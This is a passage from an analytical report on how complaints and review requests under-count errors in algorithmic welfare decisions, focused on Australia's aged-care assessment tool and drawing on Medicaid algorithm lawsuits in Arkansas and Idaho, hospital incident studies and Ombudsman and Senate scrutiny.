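Robodebt's managers had good reason to examine the scheme because several people had criticised it in the same way. But they couldn't work out from those objections, or from the number of complaints, how many of the debts were false. Many people never report a wrong result because they don't notice it, or they notice it and do nothing. The gap between the errors that occur and those that people report is called under-reporting.

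### How many errors lie behind one report

A short formula relates the two:

reports = cases × error rate × share noticed × share reported

The last term is the share of noticed errors that somebody reports. If a system decides 100,000 cases and gets 4 percent of them wrong, it makes 4,000 errors. If people notice half of these and report a tenth of the ones they notice, the agency receives 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 200 reports, or one for every 20 errors. A manager who divided reports by cases would estimate the error rate at 0.2 percent instead of 4 percent.

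The formula counts only justified reports, but some people complain about correct results. If 0.5 percent of the 96,000 people with correct results do so, the agency receives another 480 reports. Most of its 680 reports are then mistaken, while 3,800 real errors remain unreported. A manager who looked into a few dozen complaints could easily conclude that the public was exaggerating the problem.

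Working backwards is harder, because an agency usually knows only how many cases it decided and how many reports it received. In March 2026 Australia's aged-care minister, Sam Rae, said on the radio that the IAT was "doing a good job". According to HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026), he pointed out that people had requested only 800 reviews after more than 180,000 assessments, which is less than half a percent. But even if every request was justified, 800 requests would fit very different error rates:

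| Error rate | Wrong results in 180,000 assessments | Share of affected people who would have requested a review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 44% |
| 4% | 7,200 | 11% |
| 20% | 36,000 | 2% |

The number of requests can't show which row is closest to the truth. If many of the requests were mistaken, the error rate could also be below 1 percent.

A rise in requests is ambiguous for the same reason. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is about ten times as many per month. The tool may have made more errors than the old process, but news coverage may also have led more people to question their level or told them they could ask for a review. Publicity alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold rise, so the department had good reason to investigate the cause.

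### What happened to the review requests

In an internal review, the agency reconsiders its own decision at the request of the person affected. In the first half of 2026, officials told a Senate inquiry that the department had received about 800 such requests since 1 November. It had finalised 181 of them and made a different decision in 24, The Medical Republic reports. That is 13 percent of the finalised reviews and 3 percent of all requests, but neither figure is the tool's error rate.

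One reason is that the people in these figures chose to apply. Someone who thinks her level is about right has no reason to do so, so wrong levels are probably more common among the requests than among assessments in general. But someone with dementia and no family may have a badly wrong level and never apply. The first effect would make the figures overstate how common wrong levels are, the second would make them understate it, and nobody knows the size of either.

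The 3 percent figure also wrongly counts the 619 unfinished requests as rejections. Opposition politicians made the same mistake when criticising the government. The Nationals Victoria's *Labor's scandalous aged care failings called out* called the process "inhumane and getting harsher" because only 5 of 678 requests had succeeded by 24 February, compared with 36 percent of reviews in an earlier period. But most of the 678 people were probably still waiting for an answer. A month earlier, the department had resolved only two of 414 requests, according to The Nationals Victoria's *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge* (2026).

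| Count | Requests | Finalised | Changed | Changed as a share of requests | Changed as a share of finalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 678 | Unknown | 5 | 0.7% | Unknown |
| Senate hearing | About 800 | 181 | 24 | 3% | 13% |
| Early June | 989 | 606 | 132 | 13% | 22% |

The share of requests that led to a change rose from under 1 percent to 13 percent in less than four months, mostly because the department was working through its backlog. Between the last two counts, it finalised 425 more requests and changed the decision in 108 of them, or 25 percent, about twice the earlier rate. It may have dealt with the simplest refusals first, or reviewers may have become more willing to change decisions.

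A request can be finalised without a reviewer deciding whether the level was right. By early June, according to Liao, the department had affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Another 215 people had withdrawn their requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. (These add up to 541, which leaves 65 finalised requests unexplained.) People might withdraw because a new assessment has solved the problem, because they have moved to a nursing home or because they have given up. If we count only the 224 decisions that the department affirmed, changed or set aside, it changed or set aside 59 percent.

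The department changed 132 decisions, which is 13 percent of those people asked it to review and 59 percent of those it ruled on, so a minister could cite the lower figure and a critic the higher one. Neither figure covers the roughly 179,000 assessments that nobody asked the department to review.

### When the reviewer must follow the same rule

Even a complete set of reviews would miss some errors. A reviewer can correct a false answer and rerun the algorithm, but must still apply the Aged Care Rules, as assessors do. A reviewer would therefore have had to affirm Mrs Hale's Level 3, because her form was accurate and the algorithm could not take account of her husband's operation.

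Suppose 100 people who all get too little care ask for a review. In 20 cases the assessor entered a wrong answer, and in the other 80 the rule gives too little weight to dementia. Reviewers who apply the rule correctly will change 20 decisions and uphold 80. The department could then report upholding 80 percent of the disputed decisions, although those 80 people still get too little care.

A high rate of changes would be just as hard to interpret without knowing the reasons for them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* urges agencies to learn from tribunal decisions, which it calls independent expert feedback. It says agencies sometimes leave fairly junior lawyers to handle these decisions and apply each one only to the case it decided. Internal reviews are less independent, but an agency can still sort them by cause. The Ombudsman later criticised the department for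 doing too little to sort complaints about the IAT in this way.

### Complaints that the review figures leave out

Many people who are unhappy with their result do something other than request a review. In June 2026 Senator David Pocock told officials about a man with severely impaired sight who could find his toilet only because he knew the layout of his house. He couldn't see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. According to Pocock, the algorithm treated him as mobile and continent and gave him Level 2, although any experienced clinician could see that he needed Level 4. Rintoul reports that the man's daughter moved in with him and used up her long-service leave while he waited for a reassessment. A reassessment is a new interview, so he is among the 989 review requests only if he also asked for a review.

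Others turn to an advocate. The Older Persons Advocacy Network handled about 7,500 requests for information and help with home support in the three months after the IAT became binding, according to HelloCare. This was about 2,500 more than in the previous quarter, an increase of roughly 50 percent. Not all of these requests concerned the algorithm, and any large new programme would confuse some people. Still, the increase alone was several times the number of formal review requests in a similar period, so the department would have learned a lot by asking the network what people were calling about.

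Complaint counts can also mislead when they come from the wrong body. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, which regulates providers, received 57,960 complaints between January 2020 and October 2025 and classified only 10 of them under assessment. Those years came before the binding algorithm, but the number would have been a poor guide to the quality of assessments anyway, because people mostly go to the commission about their nursing home or home-care company.

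Some groups are also less likely to complain than others. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) says the commission routinely missed its targets for handling complaints, and that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people found the process hard to navigate and culturally unsafe. If one group reports 10 percent of the errors that affect it and another reports 2 percent, the first will produce five times as many reports from the same number of errors. An agency that responded only to the volume of complaints would then concentrate on the first group, even though both had experienced the same number of errors.

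### What hospitals have learned about under-reporting

Hospitals offer better evidence on under-reporting because researchers can read patients' records, find the harmful events and check how many of them staff reported. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues published a study of 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Reviewers looked for clues such as an order for an antidote, then read further to see whether treatment had harmed the patient. They found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four.

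A larger American investigation found better reporting, but most harm still went unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured 14 percent of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older people. Hospital administrators said that staff had not seen 62 percent of the events as reportable. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. (The figures total 101 because of rounding.) So for most of the unreported events, the question of filling in a form did not come up. A nurse may know that a patient has become confused after taking a new drug, for example, but think of it as an ordinary side effect.

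These percentages don't apply to home care. Hospital staff may worry about blame when they report a colleague's mistake, while a client has a reason to dispute a low budget. But the client may not know what level she should have received, or may be too ill to ask for a review. If only 1,800 levels were wrong, Rae's 800 requests would mean that 44 percent of the people affected had asked for a review. That is possible, but it is a high rate to assume without evidence.

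Checking records doesn't find everything either. In a 2007 paper, Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues identified 324 safety incidents in about 1,000 admissions to a British hospital. Of these, 270 appeared only in the review of case notes, 21 only in staff reports and 33 in both. The reviewers therefore found 33 of the 54 incidents that staff reported, or 61 percent. If they also found 61 percent of all incidents, the 303 on their list would imply a total of about 500, and both methods would have missed around 170. This estimate assumes that incidents on one list were no more likely than the rest to be on the other. Serious incidents were probably more likely to appear on both, in which case the true total would be higher.

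An agency could make the same estimate for its own errors by comparing, for example, the cases assessors refer with the cases families complain about. It would need to record both in enough detail to tell when a referral and a complaint concern the same person.

### What patients report that staff do not

In a paper published in 2018, the psychologists Alex Gillespie and Tom Reader studied what patients' complaints add to reports from staff. They analysed 1,110 complaints about health care in England and coded each one by the problem, the stage of care and the harm described. They argued that complaints were particularly useful for detecting problems in the "blind spots" of hospital monitoring, which included difficulty getting admitted, problems after discharge, failures involving several departments, and things that staff should have done but didn't.

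Most of these problems are hard to see from any single ward. A nurse who sends a patient home on Friday won't see that no one came to change the dressing on Sunday, but the patient's husband will. He can also connect a lost referral in one department with a cancelled appointment in another, because he was present for both. Home-care clients and their families are in much the same position.

In later research, Gillespie and Reader used software to look for safety incidents in more than 140,000 pieces of online feedback about English hospitals. Hospitals whose patients described more incidents tended to have higher death rates, but the number of incidents reported by staff was not associated with death rates. This is good evidence that the patients' accounts contained real information about safety. Staff reports are still useful, but a hospital may record many incidents because its staff take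 safety seriously and feel able to speak up. An agency therefore can't assume that the service with the fewest staff reports is the safest.

### How clusters of reports help

Several rejected requests for more care can reveal a change that would be hard to detect from one, provided that someone knows how many rejections to expect. Suppose a provider has usually seen 2 rejections in every 100 requests, and the latest 100 produce 8. If the requests are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of exactly *k* rejections is roughly e⁻² × 2ᵏ / *k*!, the Poisson formula for rare events. The chances for 0 to 7 rejections add up to 99.89 percent, which leaves 0.11 percent for 8 or more, or about one batch in 900. Flexi Care's reported rise in rejections would be much less likely still to occur by chance.

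The calculation can mislead when many providers use it. If 900 providers each check one batch, about one will see 8 or more rejections even though nothing has changed, and that provider is the most likely to call a journalist. The provider can reduce the risk of a false alarm by also counting its next 100 requests, because two such batches in a row would occur by chance only about once in 800,000 tries. The requests may also not be independent. For example, if one strict assessor handled all eight rejected clients, the cause may be the assessor and not the algorithm.

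A cluster that passes these checks shows that the system is treating requests differently from before. But the old approval rate may have been too generous, as it may have been for Flexi Care's clients, so the provider also needs clinicians to compare the results with what the clients need.

Providers can combine their cases to find what affected clients have in common. Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results from the IAT, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). If 90 of 150 examples concerned clients with dementia, that would be twice the expected number if 30 percent of all clients had dementia, but no more than expected if 60 percent did. An excess could also arise because providers checked clients with dementia more closely, so it would be a reason to test how the algorithm handles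 dementia, but not proof of a fault.

Complaints can also accumulate long after a problem begins. The Public Service Ombudsman's *Wheelchair services report*, which concerns a British service and not algorithms, says complaints to the ombudsman rose from 8 in 2020–21 to 110 in 2025–26. That increase is too large to be due to chance. But Alex Cowan, a wheelchair user and consultant, said disabled people had known about the delays for many years. The eight complaints in 2020–21 were therefore a poor measure of how well the service worked then, and part of the later rise may be due to people learning where to complain.

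### What a random audit adds

An agency can estimate an error rate directly by drawing cases at random and checking each one. Because every case has the same chance of selection, the sample includes people who never noticed an error and people who were too tired to report it. If 4 percent of the sampled cases are wrong, the best estimate for all cases is also 4 percent.

Rintoul reports that nobody outside the Australian department had audited the IAT's actual results by June 2026. Pocock complained that officials had not asked clinicians to assess older people independently and compare their conclusions with the algorithm's. Blair Comley, the department's secretary, replied that policymakers increasingly check each step of development instead of evaluating only the finished product. He found it hard to say whether the final algorithm was, say, 97 percent the same as the one they had tested.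 Checking each step is sensible, but only a test of the final version would measure the effects of late changes, which can be large even when the changes are small.

The sample can be quite small. For a margin of error *m* and an expected error rate *p*, the usual formula for 95 percent confidence is:

sample size = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

| Expected error rate | Margin of error | Cases needed |
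|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 percentage points | 369 |
| 4% | 1 percentage point | 1,475 |
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 1,537 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases. The total number of assessments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an audit of 400 cases would be almost as precise for 180,000 assessments as for 50,000. If the audit found 16 wrong levels, the true error rate would probably lie between about 2.5 and 6.4 percent. Officials said that interviews with complex clients take up to three hours. If all 400 took that long, they would take one clinician 1,200 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. That is little work for a programme that had carried out 180,000 assessments in less than five months.

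A sample of this size reveals much less about small groups. If one client in 1,000 has a particular disease, there is a 67 percent chance that an audit of 400 won't include anyone who has it. The agency would have to sample that group separately, and complaints can help it decide which groups to choose. It should report those results separately or weight them by the group's share of all clients, because otherwise the extra cases would distort the overall error rate.

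The auditors have to judge what care each person needs if they are to find badly chosen rules as well as wrong answers and faulty code, and they can make mistakes too. If the true error rate is 4 percent and the auditors catch every error but wrongly reject 3 percent of the correct care levels, they will report nearly 7 percent. To reduce such mistakes, two clinicians could assess each person separately, and a third could settle their disagreements.

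Once an agency has a reliable error rate, it can use the reporting formula to work out what share of errors its complaints miss. If the audit implied 7,200 wrong levels and 400 of the 800 review requests were justified, about 6 percent of the errors would have been found through requests. The agency should repeat the audit after a software change or a surge in publicity, because either could alter the share of people who notice or report an error.

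## How courts, journalists, ombudsmen and parliaments establish the fault

An agency can choose not to run such an audit, and neither Mrs Hale's assessor nor her husband can force it to. But a newspaper or a legal charity hears from many families and can compare their cases. A court, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee can demand documents that the agency would not give Mr Hale. If a judge then rules against the agency, it can no longer answer complaints by saying that it checked the calculation and found no error.

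### Arkansas: a mistake that came out in court

Until 2016, nurses who assessed disabled people for Medicaid home care in Arkansas used their own judgement to set the hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet, had 56 hours a week. In 2016 a nurse entered her answers into a new program, which gave her 32 hours although her condition had not improved.

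Colin Lecher told her story in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, which The Verge published in 2018. Other clients who had lost hours were calling Legal Aid of Arkansas, where the lawyer Kevin De Liban tried to find out why their hours had been cut. The nurses couldn't tell him, and he recalled their answer as "It's not me; it's the computer."

Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016, arguing that the state had not properly told people about the change or given them a usable way to challenge it. The case gave De Liban access to the rules. Only about 60 of the assessment's many items affected the hours, and the algorithm used them to sort people into groups. Some people lost dozens of hours a month because they scored three instead of four on one of a handful of items. De Liban also found that an assessor had recorded a client as having no foot problems because the client's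 foot had been amputated.

When Brant Fries, the algorithm's designer, gave evidence, De Liban asked whether he could work out a person's group by hand from her answers. Fries tried it with the answers of Ethel Jacobs, one of the clients. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that the program had used the wrong calculation and that the state would restore Jacobs's hours. A software company had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account properly for diabetes. A separate coding mistake, concerning cerebral palsy, affected hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

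Once the right person had both the rule and the answers, he redid the calculation quickly. The nurses had the answers but not the rule, and nobody at the agency had made the comparison before the lawsuit.

A second case, in the state courts, decided the system's future. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017. In May 2018 he struck down the rule that allowed its use. When the state tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, he held the agency in contempt of court. The agency moved to a different assessment in 2019.

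Griffen ruled against the state because it had not given the public proper notice of the new method before adopting it. He did not have to decide whether 32 hours were enough for Dobbs. A state that lost on this ground could correct the code, announce the same rule properly and use it again, and a client who lost hours under the new version would need a different argument.

### Idaho: a formula built on faulty data

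Families in Idaho had to sue to see the formula used to set Medicaid budgets. The state sets an annual budget for each adult with a developmental disability who gets help to live outside an institution, and in 2011 many of these budgets fell. Richard Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, said in a 2017 interview with his colleague Jay Stanley that people were suddenly losing 20 or 30 percent. He said that when he asked the state why, it replied that the formula was a trade secret.

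The families sued in January 2012, in a case known as *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The court made the state disclose the formula, which was in a spreadsheet, and the families' lawyers had experts examine it. Eppink said the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of data-entry errors and other problems, then based the formula on the rest.

Discarding bad records can be sensible, but it matters which ones are discarded. Suppose the state starts with 3,000 records and discards 2,000. If the mistakes were spread evenly, the remaining 1,000 might still produce a usable formula. But people with complicated needs tend to have longer records, with more places for a mistake, so many of their records could be among the 2,000. The formula would then reflect mostly simpler cases and could set budgets too low for people with several serious conditions. A mother could report that her son's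 budget had fallen although his needs hadn't changed, but she couldn't discover the problem with the formula from one budget letter.

Judge Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts for the first claimants in 2012. He later allowed a class action for about 4,000 people and extended the protection to them, and a federal appeals court upheld his order in June 2015. In March 2016 he ruled that the state had violated the constitutional right to due process, because the formula produced arbitrary results and people had neither an adequate explanation of their budgets nor a fair way to challenge them. Under a settlement approved in January 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method and to protect people's budgets in the meantime. Work on the replacement was still under way several years later.

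Winmill's ruling went further into the substance than Griffen's, since his reasons for finding the budgets arbitrary included the faulty data. It also mattered that the case was a class action covering 4,000 people. In Arkansas, the state restored Jacobs's hours as soon as it found the mistake, which was good for her. But an agency can also concede individual cases tactically, before a judge can rule on its method, and that is much harder in a class action of this size.

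### How the press and advocates built the case against the IAT

People disputed Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool mainly through newspapers, advocacy groups and Parliament. On 9 February 2026, three months after assessors lost the ability to override the tool, Monique Ryan asked the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, in Parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care", Egan reports. Senator Paul Scarr told the Senate about someone with motor neurone disease who had asked for more support and got a result that gave them less.

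By late March, according to Aged Care Insite, advocates were saying that the tool failed to reflect people's needs, while Rae insisted there were few complaints. In April the same outlet reported that hundreds of older people said the new system had downgraded them. HelloCare wrote about a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had assigned him.

Stories like these show that something happened to particular people, if the journalist has seen the letters. They are weak evidence of how often it happened, because families with a dramatic story are more likely to contact a newspaper and editors are more likely to print it. A death during a wait also does not show that the person was given the wrong priority, since a 91-year-old may die unexpectedly.

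Reporters and campaigners can't compel an agency to answer, but they can request documents under freedom of information law. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an internal email headed "Dot points on override", marked as highly important, which an official sent on 20 February, eleven days after Ryan's question. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* claims that in other released emails the department warned Rae, three days before the launch, that assessors would have no power to override the tool. If the campaigner has read them correctly, those emails show what the minister knew about the rule, though they can't show whether it gave people the right level.

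Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports that Rae answered critics of the reforms by saying the old system had allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. He may have meant the A$4.2 billion that clients of the old programme had not spent, although unspent money is not always misallocated. The article accepts that he could be right about the old system, but argues that people must still be able to understand and contest the new one. It called on the government to stop using the classification algorithm until the Commonwealth Ombudsman had finished investigating.

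### What the Ombudsman investigated

The Ombudsman's investigation became public in mid-April 2026, after a surge in complaints. Advocates welcomed it but worried about its scope. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that he was examining complaints about the tool but not the tool itself, a distinction critics found almost absurd. MND Australia, the motor neurone disease charity, had the same objection. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review wherever automated decisions affect people's care and its cost.

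Under the Ombudsman Act 1976, the Commonwealth Ombudsman can require an agency to hand over documents and its officials to answer questions. The Ombudsman can find that an agency acted unreasonably even if it broke no law, which a court usually can't do. But the Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy.

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026, almost a year after the algorithm became binding. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Orange City Life reported his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This was a serious criticism because consistency was the department's main argument for removing the override. His criticism concerned whether the public had grounds for confidence, and he had not measured how consistent the results were.

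Anderson began his findings on the override with the law, which gives assessors no authority to replace a result. He was scathing about how this had come about, and wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework". Officials had told assessment organisations that they had clear legal advice. If he was right, assessors were deferring to officials who did not fully understand the rules they were enforcing.

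The public explanation of the tool was also inadequate. Anderson found that it did not show how an assessor's entries produced a result, and called the IAT a "technological black box", EconoTimes reports. A year earlier, an official had assured colleagues that the algorithm was not a black box. They may have meant different things, since the official was thinking of experts who might examine the equations, whereas Anderson was concerned with what the public could find out.

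He also found that the department had failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's 2023 recommendations. One called for plain-language explanations, publication of the business rules and algorithms, and a way to seek review of automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

The government's account of its testing was also misleading. According to UA.News, Anderson found that official information implied that the trials and consultations concerned the current tool, when they concerned earlier versions. If Mrs Hale's assessor believes that 22,000 people tested the algorithm that gave her Level 3, he has good reason to trust it over his own impression and may not report his doubts.

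Anderson criticised the department for failing to make sure that assessment organisations carried out the quality control in their contracts, or to check that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed. This weakens the government's argument that the tool is only as good as the answers assessors give it, because the department neglected the checks that would have found bad answers.

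He also found that the department had used complaints too little to detect faults. Unlike the families, he could read the complaints together and ask for the department's records.

### The ten recommendations and the missing test

Anderson made ten recommendations. The central one was to change the law so that assessment delegates could replace an inappropriate result with their own decision. He also wanted a thorough review of the assessment legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. According to Social Mag, he recommended stronger audits and clearer explanations of how to appeal, and thought the weaknesses he had found justified an independent clinical evaluation.

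He did not do that evaluation himself, so his report does not show whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong result.

His main findings don't depend on such a measurement. Even if the algorithm gave the right level to 99 people in 100, the hundredth would still have an assessor who could see the mistake but couldn't correct it, and a family who couldn't find out how it had happened. But MND Australia had asked for an examination of the algorithm, and he examined nearly everything around it instead. If the formula gave too little weight to dementia, and the government accepted every recommendation about law and explanation, assessors would still have to override the formula one client at a time, and anyone whose assessor didn't notice the error would get too little care.

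### The government's response

Earlier in October, the government had published information about the classification algorithm and announced the new route for exceptional cases. Anderson's report discussed both steps and the department's reply, so officials had probably seen a draft of his findings. An investigation can therefore change an agency's behaviour before its findings are published, although here the department was also under pressure from the Senate and the press.

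When the report was published, Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, said, "We have heard that the assessment system isn't always getting it right," and promised to consider the report carefully. They acknowledged that errors occur but did not say whether the assessors, the code or the rule caused them, and so did not commit the government to any particular correction. The department only noted the recommendation that would have restored the delegates' power.

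That is unusual by the Ombudsman's own count. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak* covers 75 recommendations to 11 agencies, which accepted 69 outright and rejected one. *Did they do what they said they would* (2022) found that agencies had implemented, at least in part, 92 percent of the recommendations they accepted. So agencies usually do what the Ombudsman recommends, at least on paper, even though the Ombudsman cannot order them to. Partial implementation may leave much undone, though, and most recommendations are probably easier to accept than one that asks ministers to reverse a policy they have defended for a year.

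The government also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priority. It expects to publish the review and present it to Parliament in the first half of 2027. If the review appears at the end of June, the algorithm's results will have been binding on older people for 20 months. The reviewers could carry out the test that Anderson left out by comparing the algorithm's levels with independent judgements of what people need. If they only review documents, they will probably repeat much of his work.

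### The Senate committee

The Senate had sent the whole Support at Home programme to its Community Affairs References Committee on 4 November 2025, three days after the launch. The committee's *Support at Home Program* lists nine terms of reference, including prices, co-payments, hospitals and remote areas, but none mentions the assessment tool. Senators could examine the tool only as part of a broader subject, such as people's access to services, or under "any other related matters". It still dominated much of the inquiry because witnesses and submitters kept raising it.

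A Senate committee can summon witnesses, call for documents and question officials in public. Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings* records a hearing in Canberra on 1 April 2026. Much of what the public knows about the override and the number of reviews comes from senators' questions to officials. But witnesses can delay by taking a question on notice, which means answering in writing later. The Medical Republic reports that Greg Pugh of the department did this when senators asked when the government was first briefed on the possibility of using an algorithm. Ministers can also refuse to release documents by claiming that disclosure would harm the public interest.

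Written submissions included the views of people who would never appear at a hearing. National Seniors Australia's *Support at Home Program* (2026), for instance, drew on feedback and research from a community of more than 300,000 people. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry* made 19 recommendations and described design flaws that undermined the programme's purpose.

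The committee published an interim report in November 2026, also with 19 recommendations, and extended its inquiry to November 2027. According to HeadTopics, it asked for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, and for a review of what clients pay towards their care. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that the committee was also concerned that the government's new mechanism for people with complex needs lacked flexibility at that point. Where the override happens matters to someone like Mrs Hale, because the government's route would send her case to the department.

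News reports described the criticism as coming from across the political spectrum, but senators from the governing Labor party declined to comment until the final report. References committees normally have a chair and a majority from outside the government, and the Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne chaired this one. Greens and conservatives rarely want the same aged-care policy, so their agreement is some evidence of a fault, though weaker evidence than criticism from Labor senators would have been.

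Rae's response was mainly about money. He said that the government had doubled the aged-care budget to A$44 billion and that providers had been slower than expected to meet demand. In Parliament, the crossbencher Rebekha Sharkie replied that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and cited figures from Ageing Australia that providers had room for another 30,000 people. A shortage of carers could explain part of the queue, but it does not affect whether an assessor should be able to correct a level she knows is wrong.

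### What each route can compel, and whom it misses

Only the American judges could order an agency to stop. The Australian Senate's bill to restore the override also had to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

| Route | What it can compel | Time taken | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Documents, testimony and a change in practice | Arkansas: about 28 months from the new system to the final ruling. Idaho: about five years from the cuts to the ruling | People without a lawyer, and people harmed by a rule that is lawful |
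| Press and advocates | Nothing, apart from documents under freedom of information law | A few months | People with undramatic cases or no one to speak for them |
| Ombudsman | Documents and answers | About six months from the announcement of the investigation | People who never complain |
| Senate committee | Witnesses and documents, unless ministers successfully resist | A year to the interim report and two to the final one | People whom no senator or organisation has heard from |

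These times are not directly comparable, because the courts helped some people before their final rulings. The Arkansas court gave some clients their hours back long before its final ruling, and Winmill protected the first Idaho families within a year of their lawsuit. The Ombudsman took less time to report than either court took to reach a final ruling, but his report did not raise anyone's funding. A temporary order may help a family that has just lost 24 hours of care a week more than a thorough report would.

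The main obstacle to getting such an order is finding a lawyer to take the case. De Liban told the court that his side had spent hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars to uncover the mistake in Jacobs's case. Few Medicaid clients could pay for that. A legal aid office did the work in Arkansas, and the ACLU took up the Idaho case. In a state where no such group stepped in, the same faults might have lasted for years without anyone proving them.

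Each route also starts with people who have a result and are alive to dispute it. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 Australians were still waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, so they had no level of care to dispute. Head Topics reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for their home-care funding. Some of their families may have written to the Ombudsman or a senator, but many would have had little reason to challenge a level of care that nobody could use any more.

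## Arrangements that help frontline reports correct a system

Courts, ombudsmen and senators usually get involved after people have lost care or spent months waiting for it. An agency could correct some faults much sooner by acting on what its own assessors report, and prevent others by asking frontline workers and clients about a system's design before launching it.

### What a county could have learned before launch

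*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines an American county that uses an algorithm to rank homeless people for housing. The county has places for fewer than half of those who need one. It used to rank people with a slow questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they had exchanged sex for money. Officials worried that such questions could retraumatise people and produce unreliable answers, so they switched to records the county already held.

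The algorithm predicts three things that might happen to an applicant who stays homeless for another year: more than four visits to an emergency room, at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, and at least one booking into jail. It turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the waiting list the applicant joins.

The county held focus groups and information sessions before the launch, but workers and service providers told the researchers that they heard nothing afterwards. One provider recalled discussing changes to the old questionnaire at least once a year. County workers said the county government had considerable doubt that people without AI expertise could say anything useful about the algorithm.

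The study gives good reason to reject that view. The researchers spoke to four county workers, five people from non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless, in individual sessions averaging 108 minutes. Each participant looked at eight comic strips about decisions in the tool's design, such as what it should predict. They suggested their own answers, heard some other participants' answers, and only then saw what the county had chosen. Because the sessions were private, a homeless person could criticise the tool without a county official in the room.

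Several of their objections were specific enough for a designer to test. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops because they have moved into a tent. Their health has probably got worse, but the records show fewer visits. A designer could check this by finding people whose visits had suddenly stopped and seeing what happened to them over the next year. The county worker also noted that the county had begun searching for homeless people who never phoned for help, and doubted that a model based on earlier applicants would work for them. Others pointed out that free clinics don't track patients' records, so the algorithm may have no data on an illness treated there.

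Some participants thought the algorithm should consider race because discrimination makes Black people more vulnerable, while several homeless participants wanted it to ignore race. The researchers did not check which objections were correct. For instance, one provider claimed that a young woman newly alone on the street is in more danger than someone who has been homeless for years, but checking this would require evidence about both groups.

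The algorithm had been in use for over two years when these conversations took place. The study therefore shows what kind of criticism the county could have heard before the launch, but not that an earlier consultation would have prevented mistakes. Some objections depended on experience with real scores, which nobody could have had before the launch. Changing what an algorithm predicts is easier before it launches, but the county would have needed to ask again a few months after the launch.

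### From one disagreement to a corrected rule

Once a system is running, a report has to pass through several steps before it can correct a fault for everyone:

1. A worker records a disagreement and the reason for it.
2. The affected person gets a prompt remedy.
3. Someone groups the report with similar ones.
4. An investigator who doesn't run the service looks for the cause.
5. The agency changes the rule or the code.
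6. It rechecks past cases.
7. It tells the worker what happened.

Agencies have carried out each of these steps somewhere, but rarely all of them for the same fault. The evidence that the steps work is limited. Most of the examples show that a step is possible but include no measure of whether fewer people got a wrong result afterwards.

Workers in the American county could record a disagreement by running an alternative assessment based on a questionnaire or, in rare cases, by requesting priority for someone. One worker made such a request for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years but scored only 3. She told Kuo and colleagues that the request took a lot of work, and said of the alternative assessment, "we're really not supposed to do that." A low number of objections in that county would therefore be weak evidence that the scores were accurate. Workers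 should be able to record a doubt in a minute or so, without also having to secure a different outcome for the client.

Australia now offers a prompt remedy by letting a delegate send a form back to the assessor to correct a mistake, which could spare someone like Mrs Hale a formal review of up to 90 days. But the delegate can do this only once per assessment, Egan reports. If the assessor corrects the answer about walking and overlooks another wrong answer, that person may still need the formal review. Correcting a single case also shouldn't close the error report. Fujitsu staff closed reports after correcting individual branches' accounts, and left the fault in Horizon.

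In the United States, the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of things that went wrong. Analysts remove the names, group reports of similar hazards and alert the organisations that can fix them. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the regulator, which does, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The system has produced many safety alerts, but NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. In Australian aged care, the trade association Ageing Australia did some of this work by collecting more than 150 examples of results it considered wrong. The department could group reports better, because it also has the coded answers.

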